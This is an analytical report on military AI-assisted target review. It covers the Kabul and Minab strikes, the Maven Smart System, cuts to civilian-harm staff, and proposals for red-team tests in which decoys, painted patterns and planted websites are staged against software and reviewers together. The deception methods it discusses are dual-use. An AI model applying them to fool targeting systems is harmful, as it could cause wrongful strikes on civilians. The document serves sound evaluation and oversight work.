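Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans outside Kabul airport. Intelligence reports warned of another attack and mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. A drone followed a car of that type around the city, and the strike cell watched the driver and other men load water containers, which it mistook for explosives. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile hit the car at his home.

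The Pentagon defended the strike at first, then admitted the mistake on 17 September, after journalists had retraced Ahmadi's day. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021 that nobody had broken the law. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes. The video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, but Said thought people could easily miss the child if they weren't looking for one.

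Eight hours of watching could make such a mistake more likely. Suppose a strike cell starts out thinking a driver is equally likely to be a bomber or a man running errands. It then sees five things, such as a stop at an office or a heavy container, that are equally likely in either case. Its estimate that he is a bomber should stay at 50%. If the cell instead treats each one as twice as likely for a bomber, the odds double five times, to 32 to 1, and its estimate rises to 97%. Each further hour of ambiguous video, misread the same way, would make the cell more certain without giving it any evidence of which he is.

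The recent bombing probably also led the cell to demand less evidence, because letting a real bomber through would have been a disaster. Some commanders would defend that shift of criterion. Confirmation bias is harder to defend because it distorts the evidence before anyone applies a criterion to it.

Said recommended giving strike cells a red team, meaning someone whose job is to question the case for the target. In Kabul, such a person could have asked what the cell would expect to see if the driver were innocent, and whether anything it had seen so far ruled out his innocence.

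It is uncertain how well assigning a dissenter works. In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), groups did better when a member sincerely disagreed than when a member was told to play devil's advocate. An assigned dissenter objects to every target, so the commander learns nothing from the objection itself. It becomes useful when the dissenter finds a fact that the others overlooked, which requires access to information, enough time and the authority to delay a strike. An army could measure the effect by giving the same test nominations to cells with and without a dissenter.

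### The civilian-harm plan and its reduction

In January 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a wider reform of how the armed forces prevent, investigate and respond to civilian deaths. The Pentagon published the resulting Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan that August. The plan included measures against cognitive bias, such as red teams, to reduce misidentified targets. In December 2023, the Pentagon made the plan standing policy through Instruction 3000.17.

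In a report dated 13 May 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) assessed how well the Pentagon had carried out the plan. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the inspectors found progress until early 2025, including a steering committee and a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. After February 2025, the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army proposed major changes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced no decision on them, but the Pentagon began shutting down parts of the programme. It also stopped funding a database for tracking civilian harm, according to The Intercept (2026).

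Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that the Pentagon asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal legal provisions behind the programme. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leadership that cutting off its funding already broke the law. Just Security, a law journal, also concludes that the Pentagon is violating federal law and its own policy.

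Former staff told ProPublica that about 90% of the civilian-harm mission was gone and that most commands had no more than one adviser. At Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, a team of ten shrank to one, though the command later refilled a few posts for the Iran campaign. A Central Command spokesman denied that only one person had worked on the mission but gave no other number, according to TribLive. Much of the detail comes from people who worked in the programme and opposed its reduction, but the inspector general's findings leave little doubt that the reduction took place.

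The cuts matter for target review because civilian-harm staff ask different questions about a site than intelligence analysts do. An analyst checking whether a compound still belongs to a naval unit may examine its jetties and vehicles, while a civilian-harm specialist looks for playgrounds and people coming and going. Two reviewers with different questions are less likely to make the same mistake than two who are both trying to confirm a military site. It is unclear how many strike cells ever had an assigned dissenter, or whether any still do.

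### How Maven presents a nomination

The targeting software came into wider use while the civilian-harm staff shrank. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have computers analyse drone video. Its main product today is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how a user goes from a picture to a strike.

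1. The system gathers data from many sources onto one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, and the number has since grown.
2. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video for military objects and draw a yellow box around each one they find.
3. A person checks the software's label.
4. The user selects the target, and the software ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike it by time, distance and fuel.
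5. The user orders the strike and watches the result through the same system.

Language models also let analysts question the data in ordinary words and ask for patterns in thousands of detections. The display outlines schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, but only if somebody has recorded them. A former official told TribLive that the no-strike list was known to be out of date and that work on updating it had stopped under Hegseth.

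The map could help reviewers notice deception. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. A reviewer who can bring up radar and radio intercepts beside a suspicious picture may discover in seconds that they don't match it.

Commanders decide whether reviewers can use the saved time that way. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one that needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison does not include a rate of false nominations, and the smaller cell has far fewer people who might notice something odd. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but its evidence concerns speed and staffing.

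The latest public accuracy figures for Maven seem to be those published in 2024. Press reports that year, based on Pentagon data, said Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions such as snow. CSIS says Maven has improved dramatically since its 2024 assessment, which is plausible given how quickly AI has advanced. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the Iran war.

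Even a current figure of this kind would not give the catch rate, because it measures the software's accuracy before a person checks its work. It also combines missed tanks with objects wrongly called tanks. If the software has improved as much as CSIS suggests, false nominations have probably become rarer, which would strengthen the prevalence effect.

Another risk is software that reports high confidence when it is wrong. Air Force Times describes an earlier Air Force targeting program that was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. A reviewer who used that score to choose which nominations to check carefully would have skipped most of the errors.

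### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 dead children and 14 adults.

The building had once been part of the naval base next door. Officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still described a military site, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a reprint of New York Times reporting.

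According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes Los Angeles Times reporting, at least one analyst noted the change in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official target database. Reviewers looked at the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, still depends heavily on manual entry, and has never been connected to at least two other intelligence databases. Its replacement is years late.

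The imagery was also old, dating from seven years before the strike, or about 2019, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. But the site had apparently changed before then. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, says that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls, playground markings and a football pitch.

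If both reports are right, the picture on file may already have shown a school. A newer image would still have been better, and the copy on file may have been less clear than the one journalists studied. But as with the child in the Kabul video, someone probably had to be looking for signs of civilian life to see them. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes the related point that reviewers who had outdated information and did not compare old and new pictures had little reason to doubt the target.

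Senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

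American rules already require an expiry date for the intelligence behind a target, but at Minab a commander could apparently override the expiry warning and keep the target. Such warnings may also have been very common, since target data in Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s. People who see the same alert on file after file learn to dismiss it.

It is also unclear whether Central Command asked the intelligence agencies for vetting, which is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. According to Erfan's account of Bloomberg's findings, no civilian-harm official reviewed the site.

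American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. That pace suggests senior commanders had little time for any single file, but it doesn't mean that anyone reviewed the school in 86 seconds, because staff can prepare files in advance and many people work in parallel. The campaign later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, or one every three to five minutes, a figure Al-Monitor attributes to CSIS.

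### The dispute about the software's role

Early reports mostly cleared the software. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame, and that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Semafor's sources blamed people rather than the software.

By September the emphasis had changed, and an unreleased Pentagon review had reportedly found that outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-harm staff and reliance on Maven all contributed, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026). Erfan reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

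Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The first claim is reasonable as it applies to the record, which Palantir didn't write. But if Maven was not supposed to find bad intelligence and some of its users thought it would, then Palantir and those users each left the job to the other. This resembles social loafing, except that Maven may not have been checking the intelligence at all.

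Software could have contributed in two ways, and separating them makes the accounts easier to reconcile. It could have misidentified the school and nominated it as a target, though there is no public evidence that it did. It could also have helped staff turn an old record into an approved target so fast that nobody questioned the record. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues for the second explanation, saying that AI amplified existing failures without necessarily creating the bad intelligence. This explanation fits the reported facts best, but it rests largely on accounts from unnamed officials.

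The Pentagon could settle much of the argument by publishing its findings, but O'Connor reports that it had not done so by 26 November 2026. An investigator from outside Central Command submitted a first version in April, and the command kept it. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command also restricted access to interviews with the people involved, although other commanders were still striking Iran and could have used the lessons.

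By early July, commanders had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to work out what happened. One American official said the independent investigation replaced this stage, while a source said both could have gone ahead together.

Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it only copies existing tasks. He thought the biggest risk was that nobody would check the results afterwards. Keeping records would be a first step toward such checks. After strikes in Iraq in February 2024, a senior official praised the use of AI to find targets, but Central Command later said it did not know whether AI had been involved, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*.

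Without such records, it is hard to tell whether Maven has made errors more or less common. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early use of the system in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. This doesn't show that Maven caused the rise, since the number of strikes or the rules for approving them may also have changed.

### What changed after Minab

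Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a September 2026 Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Analysts receive more open-source information, such as public maps, websites and social media. Staff also have stricter procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike. By November, Palantir had made civilian protection part of how it presents itself, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

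These changes address the known failures at Minab fairly directly. A Reuters investigation found that the school had its own website and was active on social media, so even a simple comparison with public information should have raised a question. Nobody has published how often the new flags catch a false nomination, or how often they appear on valid ones. One known case is also a poor test of the flags, because developers can adjust the software until it catches that case.

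Nobody has reported enemy deception at Kabul or Minab. In both cases, anyone who looked in the right place could have found the truth. The table considers how the same changes might work against an opponent who tries to hide it.

| Change | Outdated record, as at Minab | Physical decoy | Planted information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly flags | Should help if the software can see newer evidence | Help if another sensor contradicts the picture | Help if the enemy has left some sources untouched |
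| More open-source information | Strong help in towns, where people leave public traces | Little help with a launcher in open country | May do harm, because the enemy can write it |
| Refreshed target reviews | Strong help if reviewers get a new image | Help if reviewers compare several dates | Little help unless reviewers trace each report to its origin |

Anomaly flags look like the most promising safeguard against decoys, because the more sources Maven compares, the more an enemy has to fake. But a decoy that is consistent across all the sources would raise no flag, and would look safer to strike than an ordinary target with one harmless discrepancy.

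Taking a new image of a target just before a strike would expose a building that has changed use, but a decoy would still appear in the new image. Reviewers would need to look for signs of activity since the last image, such as fresh tracks. An enemy could also abandon a base and park old vehicles in it, so the presence of military equipment in a new image is weak confirmation that the target is valid.

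Open-source information has the most obvious weakness, because anyone can publish it. If a school website is enough to stop a strike, an enemy can create one for an ammunition depot. Reviewers would then spare a valid target, and after discovering a few such tricks they might start to ignore the websites of real schools. Someone could also post false reports that a civilian building houses fighters to get American forces to destroy it. Checking the age of a source offers some protection, because a website with years of photographs and parents' comments is harder to fake than a page that appeared last month, and a copy archived before the war is harder still.

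### Whether the new check is independent

Maven finds potential targets partly by cross-referencing the Defense Intelligence Agency's military databases with other information, according to Defense One (2026). It now also checks the intelligence behind those targets. If the check uses only the same database, the nomination will match the record because it came from that record. Repeating the check or using a better language model would not solve this problem.

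The software does use other sources, so its independence varies from target to target. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 nominations are false, and that recent outside evidence exists for 600 nominations, including 12 of the false ones. If the software flags 80% of those 12 and mistakenly flags 10% of the valid nominations in the same group, about one in 220 of the group's unflagged nominations would be false. The software would flag none of the other 400, because it would have nothing to compare them with, and one in 50 of them would be false, the same rate as before the check.

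On a screen that shows only whether a target was flagged, unflagged targets that were checked look the same as those that were not. Reviewers may trust both groups equally, as the German radiologists seem to have looked less closely at mammograms that software had tagged as normal. An enemy who understood this would put decoys where outside evidence is scarce. If 16 of the 20 false nominations were in the unchecked group, one in 25 of the unflagged targets in that group would be false.

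The display should therefore distinguish "checked against newer evidence" from "nothing to check against", and show the date and origin of any newer evidence. If there was nothing to check a target against, a commander could require a new sensor pass or a stated reason for going ahead without one. Staff who expected Maven to find stale intelligence before it had a function for doing so will probably rely on it more now that it has one.

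Corrections also need to reach the authoritative databases. The Yeshiva World reports that Maven can't correct outdated information in them. If an analyst rejects a flagged target but nobody changes the master record, the same building can be nominated again in the next campaign. The 2019 note about Minab failed in much the same way. Letting the software correct the record automatically would be dangerous, because an enemy who deceived it once could then put a false entry into the record that every agency uses. It would be safer to suspend the disputed target at once and have a person decide, within a fixed time, whether to amend the record.

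Said's assigned dissenter could supply some of the missing independence if they did not start from Maven's file. The dissenter could receive only the coordinates, use other sources to find out what stands there, and then compare the answer with the nomination. At Minab, a web search might have been enough. Detecting a well-made decoy would require a sensor or an informant that Maven had not already used, and for some targets neither will be available.

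## Tests that attack the machine and its operators together

Since the Minab strike, the Pentagon and Palantir have changed the Maven software and its users' procedures. A red team, which plays the enemy, can stage deceptions against the whole system and count how many end in an approved target. Testing the software alone or the reviewers alone would not show how many deceptions now get past both.

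### Why separate tests mislead

Suppose a recognition program nominates half of a set of decoys as targets. In a separate test, reviewers look at the same decoys without the program and approve 30% of them. Multiplying the two figures doesn't reliably give the share of decoys that would get past both, because in the table the same decoys tend to fool both the program and the reviewers. The product, 15%, would be right only if their mistakes were unrelated.

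| Decoys | Program nominates | Reviewers approve when tested alone | Get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 crude | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 50 realistic | 80% | 55% | 44% |
| All 100 | 50% | 30% | 22.5% |

The true figure is 50% higher than the estimate. It could be even higher, because the reviewers did not see the program's label when they were tested alone. If the label raised their approval rate for realistic decoys from 55% to 65%, 26.5% of all decoys would get past both the program and the reviewers.

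Separate tests can also make a system look worse than it is. If half the deceptions were painted patterns that fool only the program, and half were inflatable launchers that fool only people, each test would show a failure rate of 50%. Multiplying those rates would suggest that 25% of the deceptions get past both, when none would. CNAS (2025), a research institute in Washington, warns more generally that technical measures of a system or its parts may not match how well it performs in operations.

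### The joint score

The joint score, $J$, is the share of staged deceptions that end in a wrong approval:

$$J = \frac{\text{wrong approvals}}{\text{staged deceptions}} = P(\text{nominated}) \times P(\text{approved} \mid \text{nominated}).$$

A lower joint score is better. The catch rate covers only false nominations that reach a reviewer, while the joint score also credits the system for decoys the program ignores.

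Testers should report both how often the program nominates decoys and how often reviewers approve those nominations, because the same joint score can have different causes. A joint score of 30% could mean that the program nominates every decoy and reviewers approve 30% of them, or that the program nominates only 35% and reviewers approve 86% of those. In the second case the reviewers add very little protection, and the system would become much more dangerous if an enemy learned to fool the program more often.

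A unit could get a perfect joint score by rejecting every nomination, or a very good one by spending a week on each. Testers therefore have to record false rejections and decision times in the same trials. They also need to separately count deceptions that hide a real target, because those succeed when the unit rejects everything.

### Undercover tests at American airports

For more than two decades, American inspectors have covertly tested airport checkpoints by trying to get prohibited items past the equipment and the staff. John Roth, then inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, counted eight such audits since 2004 in *Examining Management Practices and Misconduct at TSA* (2016). The department oversees the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers. The 2015 audit covered both the screeners and the software that marks where a body scanner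 has detected something on a passenger. Roth said in a statement that the audit was meant to test "the system as a whole" (reproduced in TechYes, *TSA screening ineffective homeland security report 2015*, 2015).

ABC News reported in June 2015, citing officials briefed on the results, that checkpoints had failed 67 of 70 tests, or 96%. If the tests were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 88% to 99%, which leaves little doubt that these testers could usually get through.

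In one test, a metal detector sounded an alarm and staff searched the tester by hand, but they missed a fake bomb taped to the tester's back. The detector would have passed if it had been tested alone. Projected X-ray images could not have revealed the failed hand search either, because they test only how people inspect bags.

The inspector general's report followed in September. According to The Washington Times (2015), investigators had visited eight airports and blamed a mixture of technology, human error and the TSA's procedures. Techdirt's *TSA* quotes Roth as saying that the results were consistent across every airport and that the testers had no special knowledge or training, which means a trained smuggler might have done even better.

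The TSA's acting director lost the job because of the June disclosure. The Department of Homeland Security also ordered the agency to retrain screeners, revise its procedures and re-examine its equipment. It is hard to tell how much this helped. After a later round of tests, members of Congress received a classified briefing that one of them called "disturbing", and International Airport Review reports that the inspector general made eight recommendations. Press reports in 2017, citing an unnamed source, put the failure rate at around 80%. Even if that is correct, the fall from 96% may reflect easier tests rather than better screening.

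Roth (2015) told Congress that the TSA classifies the results as Secret, along with any trends or comparisons, and considered this justified. Publishing them could help smugglers choose a method. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from learning which remedies worked.

The failure rates also depend heavily on what the testers try. In the European covert tests that researchers used to check the value of projected images, screeners caught 79% of the items. The items and hiding places differed from those in the American tests, so the large gap in results doesn't prove that European screeners were better.

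### Why testers should adapt

An enemy can look for whatever a fixed test library leaves out. Suppose there are ten ways to get a weapon through a checkpoint, and screeners stop 90% of attempts with nine of them but only 10% with the tenth. A library that covers all ten equally would show a catch rate of 82%. If its designers had not thought of the tenth method, the measured rate would be 90%. A tester who tries every method and repeats the ones that work will soon settle on the tenth.

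In target review, an adaptive tester could look for gaps between people's jobs as well as weaknesses in the software. If analysts assume the program checks a record's age, and its designers assume analysts do, the tester can exploit an old record that neither has checked. SERC (2026), an American research centre for systems engineering, recommends that testers of AI deliberately search for failures instead of relying on static performance measures.

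An adaptive tester's success rate does not estimate how the system performs in general. If the tester spends most attempts on the weakest point, the joint score mainly describes that point. An army can measure both weaknesses and general performance by letting the red team search for weaknesses first, then running a separate trial with a fixed mixture of deceptions and using only that trial's results to estimate general performance.

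### DARPA's red teams

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in 2019. Its researchers developed defences for machine-learning models and tools for testing them against adversarial inputs. They focused on the models rather than the people who would use them.

A newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to test attacks in more realistic conditions. DARPA's programme summary, *SABER*, says researchers have usually tested attacks in simulations or in physical settings far tidier than a battlefield, so the risks to military systems in use remain largely unknown. The programme aims to build a red team that can attack ground and air systems the armed forces could deploy within one to three years. Its manager, Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA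 that no well-developed capability existed for assessing AI already in use on the battlefield.

DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists two test systems, a ground vehicle with cameras and a laser range sensor and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. The red team has to consider effects on several sensors, so the tests should produce useful evidence about how much harder an enemy's job becomes when a decoy has to fool more than one. DARPA will also give the red team different amounts of information about the systems, which could show how much an enemy would gain by stealing the software or capturing a drone.

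SABER concerns vehicles that operate autonomously, and DARPA's summary does not mention human reviewers. Its results will not measure how well software and reviewers perform together in target review. If SABER's red team fools a drone's recognition software, someone would still have to find out whether a reviewer would approve the resulting nomination.

### Pentagon rules for testing AI

Pentagon policy comes closer to requiring a joint test. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, in which typical users try a system under realistic conditions. Testers must evaluate how well people and AI work as a team, and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour by the system, which would include nominating a decoy as a target.

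The manual covers deliberate attacks on the AI separately, under live-fire testing, which examines how well systems survive attack. This testing must include data poisoning and evasion, meaning attempts to manipulate a system into giving wrong results. The manual allows testers to combine the two kinds of testing, because both must consider the human-machine team. But a programme could apparently meet the requirements by testing its reviewers on ordinary nominations and its software against attacks, without checking whether the reviewers catch attacks that succeed against the software.

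The listed measures do not give a joint score for the machine and its operators either. They include accuracy and response time, but response time means how quickly the system responds to its user, not how long a reviewer takes to decide. The manual also requires test data that developers never see, so that they cannot adjust the software to the test. These data can still omit the method an enemy will use.

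The manual does not apply to generative AI, because the Pentagon considers its test procedures for that technology too immature. It would cover Maven's computer-vision models but apparently not the language models that analysts use to query the data. The manual could therefore leave out a reviewer who relies on a language model's summary of a target.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) required operational cybersecurity tests to include representative users, operators and network defenders, along with realistic threats. Testing people and machines together would also suit target review, because a reviewer who approves a decoy, like a network defender who ignores a warning, can allow a successful attack on software to harm the mission.

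### Fewer people to oversee the tests

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees these tests and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered a large cut in the office's staff, saying it had redundant and non-essential functions (Military Times, 2025). *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, lists 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Senator Warren's office (2026) gives a starting figure of 126.

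The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. The staff cuts don't explain all of the drop, because DOT&E also merged some entries and reviewed which programmes belonged on the list. But the remaining staff told GAO they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that the risk of undocumented failings in new weapons had increased. Former officials interviewed for Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer. The armed services still run their own tests.

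A joint test of target review needs people who understand AI, human behaviour and enemy deception, and a small office will find it hard to keep all three kinds of expert. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that surveys are often the only way to evaluate how usable a system is and how tired or overloaded its operators are. Surveys may be the best available measure of fatigue, but they can't establish how often someone approves a decoy. DOT&E judged the testing fully adequate in only 16 of the 26 evaluations it assessed that year, partly because some test conditions were unrealistic.

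The annual report has no entry on Maven, but someone may still have tested it, and the results may be classified or held by another office. Checking has become harder because, according to Senator Warren's office, DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by 31 July 2026. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that the Pentagon defends the cuts to DOT&E as a way to save money.

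### Recent exercises

No exercise published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often people and software together approve a target that an opponent has faked. The US Air Force ran experiments with human-machine teams in 2025, and Warrior Maven, a defence news site, reports that the time for a targeting task fell from ten minutes to ten seconds. That result does not show how well the teams would cope with deception, and the faster process could make the problem worse if reviewers also had to decide faster.

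In the West Point and virtual-reality drone experiments, no opponent was trying to deceive the participants. The Chinese desert exercises reportedly included an opponent who was, but the public accounts give only one side's losses and do not distinguish between mistakes by sensors, software and reviewers.

### How to run a joint exercise

The red team should be independent of both the company that supplies the software and the commander whose unit it tests, because either might prefer an easy exercise. It should use altered data, physical decoys to test whether the sensors and software nominate a fake object, and false records to test whether anyone traces a report to its source. Suitable equipment may be scarce. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for enough movable replicas of enemy air-defence vehicles, with the camouflage and decoys that their operators typically use.

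Reviewers should know that tests happen occasionally, but not when they will happen or what the red team will try. People who arrive for a "deception exercise" will look for deception and may doubt valid targets, as the radiologists doubted genuine mammograms. The red team could instead work within a longer exercise that has another purpose. The test would use real sensors and records, but nobody should connect the system to live weapons.

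Realistic conditions include the usual number of nominations per hour and plenty of valid targets. To find out whether a safeguard works, the organisers should randomly assign some crews to use it and others to follow the usual workflow. The invented results below show what they should record when the safeguard is a required second sensor.

| | Usual workflow | With second sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptions staged | 120 | 120 |
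| Program did not nominate | 40 | 40 |
| Reviewers rejected | 44 | 62 |
| Wrongly approved | 36 | 18 |
| Joint score | 30% | 15% |
| Valid nominations held back (of 6,000) | 300 | 540 |
| Average decision time | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |

The second sensor halves the joint score, and the 95% confidence interval for the improvement is about 5 to 25 percentage points. The sensor also holds back about 13 more valid targets for each extra deception caught. A commander needs the last two rows to judge whether that is worthwhile.

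This exercise would be expensive. Reviewers would spend about 700 hours on the nominations, mostly because only one in 76 is false. Making deceptions more common would save time but probably make the reviewers look better than they are. Filming each physical decoy once and showing the recording to both groups would also reduce the expense, and it would make the comparison fairer. But reviewers can't request another drone pass when watching a recording, so the organisers should also stage some deceptions live.

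A much smaller exercise can still reveal a serious weakness, as the airport tests did, but it is less useful for comparing safeguards. If 21 of 30 staged deceptions are caught, the 95% confidence interval for the share caught runs from roughly 52% to 83%. With only 30 deceptions per group, the exercise would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the safeguard raised the share caught from 70% to about 96%. To have the same chance of detecting a rise to 85%, as in the table, the exercise needs about 120 deceptions per group.

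Even 120 trials may be too few if the deceptions resemble one another. When each type of decoy appears $m$ times and results for the same type have a correlation of $\rho$, $n$ trials provide only about as much information as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With twelve types used ten times each and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 63 independent trials. Adding types of decoy would therefore help more than repeating the same ones. Results from the same crew can also be correlated, so the organisers should recruit more crews rather than keep testing a few.

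The red team should then get a chance to defeat the safeguard. In the invented exercise, it might have designed its decoys to fool a single camera. Once it knows about the second sensor, it may find a way to fool both, which would remove some of the improvement.

A joint score also goes out of date when the software or the reviewers' procedures change. The Pentagon's manual requires programmes to re-evaluate performance measures as systems and threats evolve. Maven has had dozens of changes since Minab, so repeating the full exercise after each one would be impractical. The army could run a small set of staged deceptions after every major update and repeat the full exercise if the results got noticeably worse, or if troops found a new kind of enemy decoy.

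## What laws and proposed rules require of target review

The law of war requires commanders to check their targets but leaves the method to them, and it doesn't require them to find out how well their reviewers perform. Pentagon policy and the proposals governments discussed in 2026 are more detailed, but few of them mention any of the five safeguards, and the most detailed cover weapons that strike without a reviewer.

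### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians in war, applies to anyone who plans or decides on an attack. They must do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian, a civilian building or something with special protection, such as a hospital. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that they were wrong about the target. Many governments take "feasible" to mean whatever is practically possible in the circumstances at the time.

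The amount of checking the article requires therefore depends on the time and information available. A reviewer of a planned target who could have opened a newer picture in two minutes, and didn't, would struggle to argue that the check wasn't feasible. A Patriot crew with ten seconds can do far less and still comply. The article doesn't mention any of the five safeguards, but good evidence that one works and is easy to adopt would make it harder for an army to justify leaving it out.

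The duty to verify targets covers only some kinds of deception, because its purpose is to protect civilians. If an enemy plants a false report that a school houses fighters, anyone who plans to strike the school has to try to verify the report. An attacker who fires at an inflatable launcher in an empty field wastes a missile but probably harms nobody the article protects. The same treaty lists decoys and camouflage among the lawful tricks of war. The duty therefore doesn't require an army to pay for better review just to avoid wasting missiles on decoys.

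Some of the states most involved in these debates, including the United States, Israel and Türkiye, are not parties to the protocol. Many lawyers regard the duty to verify as customary law that binds every state anyway.

### Directive 3000.09 and Congress

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war, still treated the 2023 version as current in May 2026. The directive requires that anyone who commands or operates a weapon be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. It also requires weapons to undergo a legal review and realistic testing, including against adaptive opponents who use practicable countermeasures. The testing rule comes close to requiring red-team tests, but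 it applies to weapons rather than to target review.

The directive does not cover decision-support software, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out. It applies to a drone that chooses its own targets but not to a program that sends a reviewer hundreds of nominations a day. They consider this exclusion a mistake because it rests on the assumption that such software leaves human judgement intact. The experiments in which people followed wrong advice from a machine support their view.

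Applying the directive to nominations might not change much by itself, because "appropriate" has no fixed meaning. American officials intend it to vary with the weapon, the mission and even the different functions of a single weapon. A system that shoots down drones may need less human input during an attack than an armed drone over a city. But a commander in a hurry could also decide that 20 seconds per nomination is appropriate, and the wording would not rule that out.

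Congress has mostly asked for information. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it changes the directive, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the autonomous weapons it approves or deploys. Section 1533 of the act for 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. None of these provisions sets a minimum standard for how a person reviews a target.

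### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of government experts tried to agree on the elements of a possible new instrument. The group's draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), came closest to the subject of target review in five places. Under the draft, states should:

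- train commanders and operators in what the weapon can and can't do;
- prevent and reduce automation bias "as much as possible";
- provide interfaces that people can understand;
- test weapons, including in realistic simulations of their use;
- limit the scale of an operation, including the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make on its own.

The draft gave no numbers for any of these measures and no method for reducing automation bias. Delegates then disagreed about how binding even these general measures should be. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Bangladesh warned that phrases such as "can limit" might make essential safeguards optional. Canada replied in effect that the measures should depend on context and were not cumulative obligations. By that session the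 text no longer mentioned the number of attacks, which had been the closest thing in the draft to a cap on nominations. The Red Cross, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt wanted it restored.

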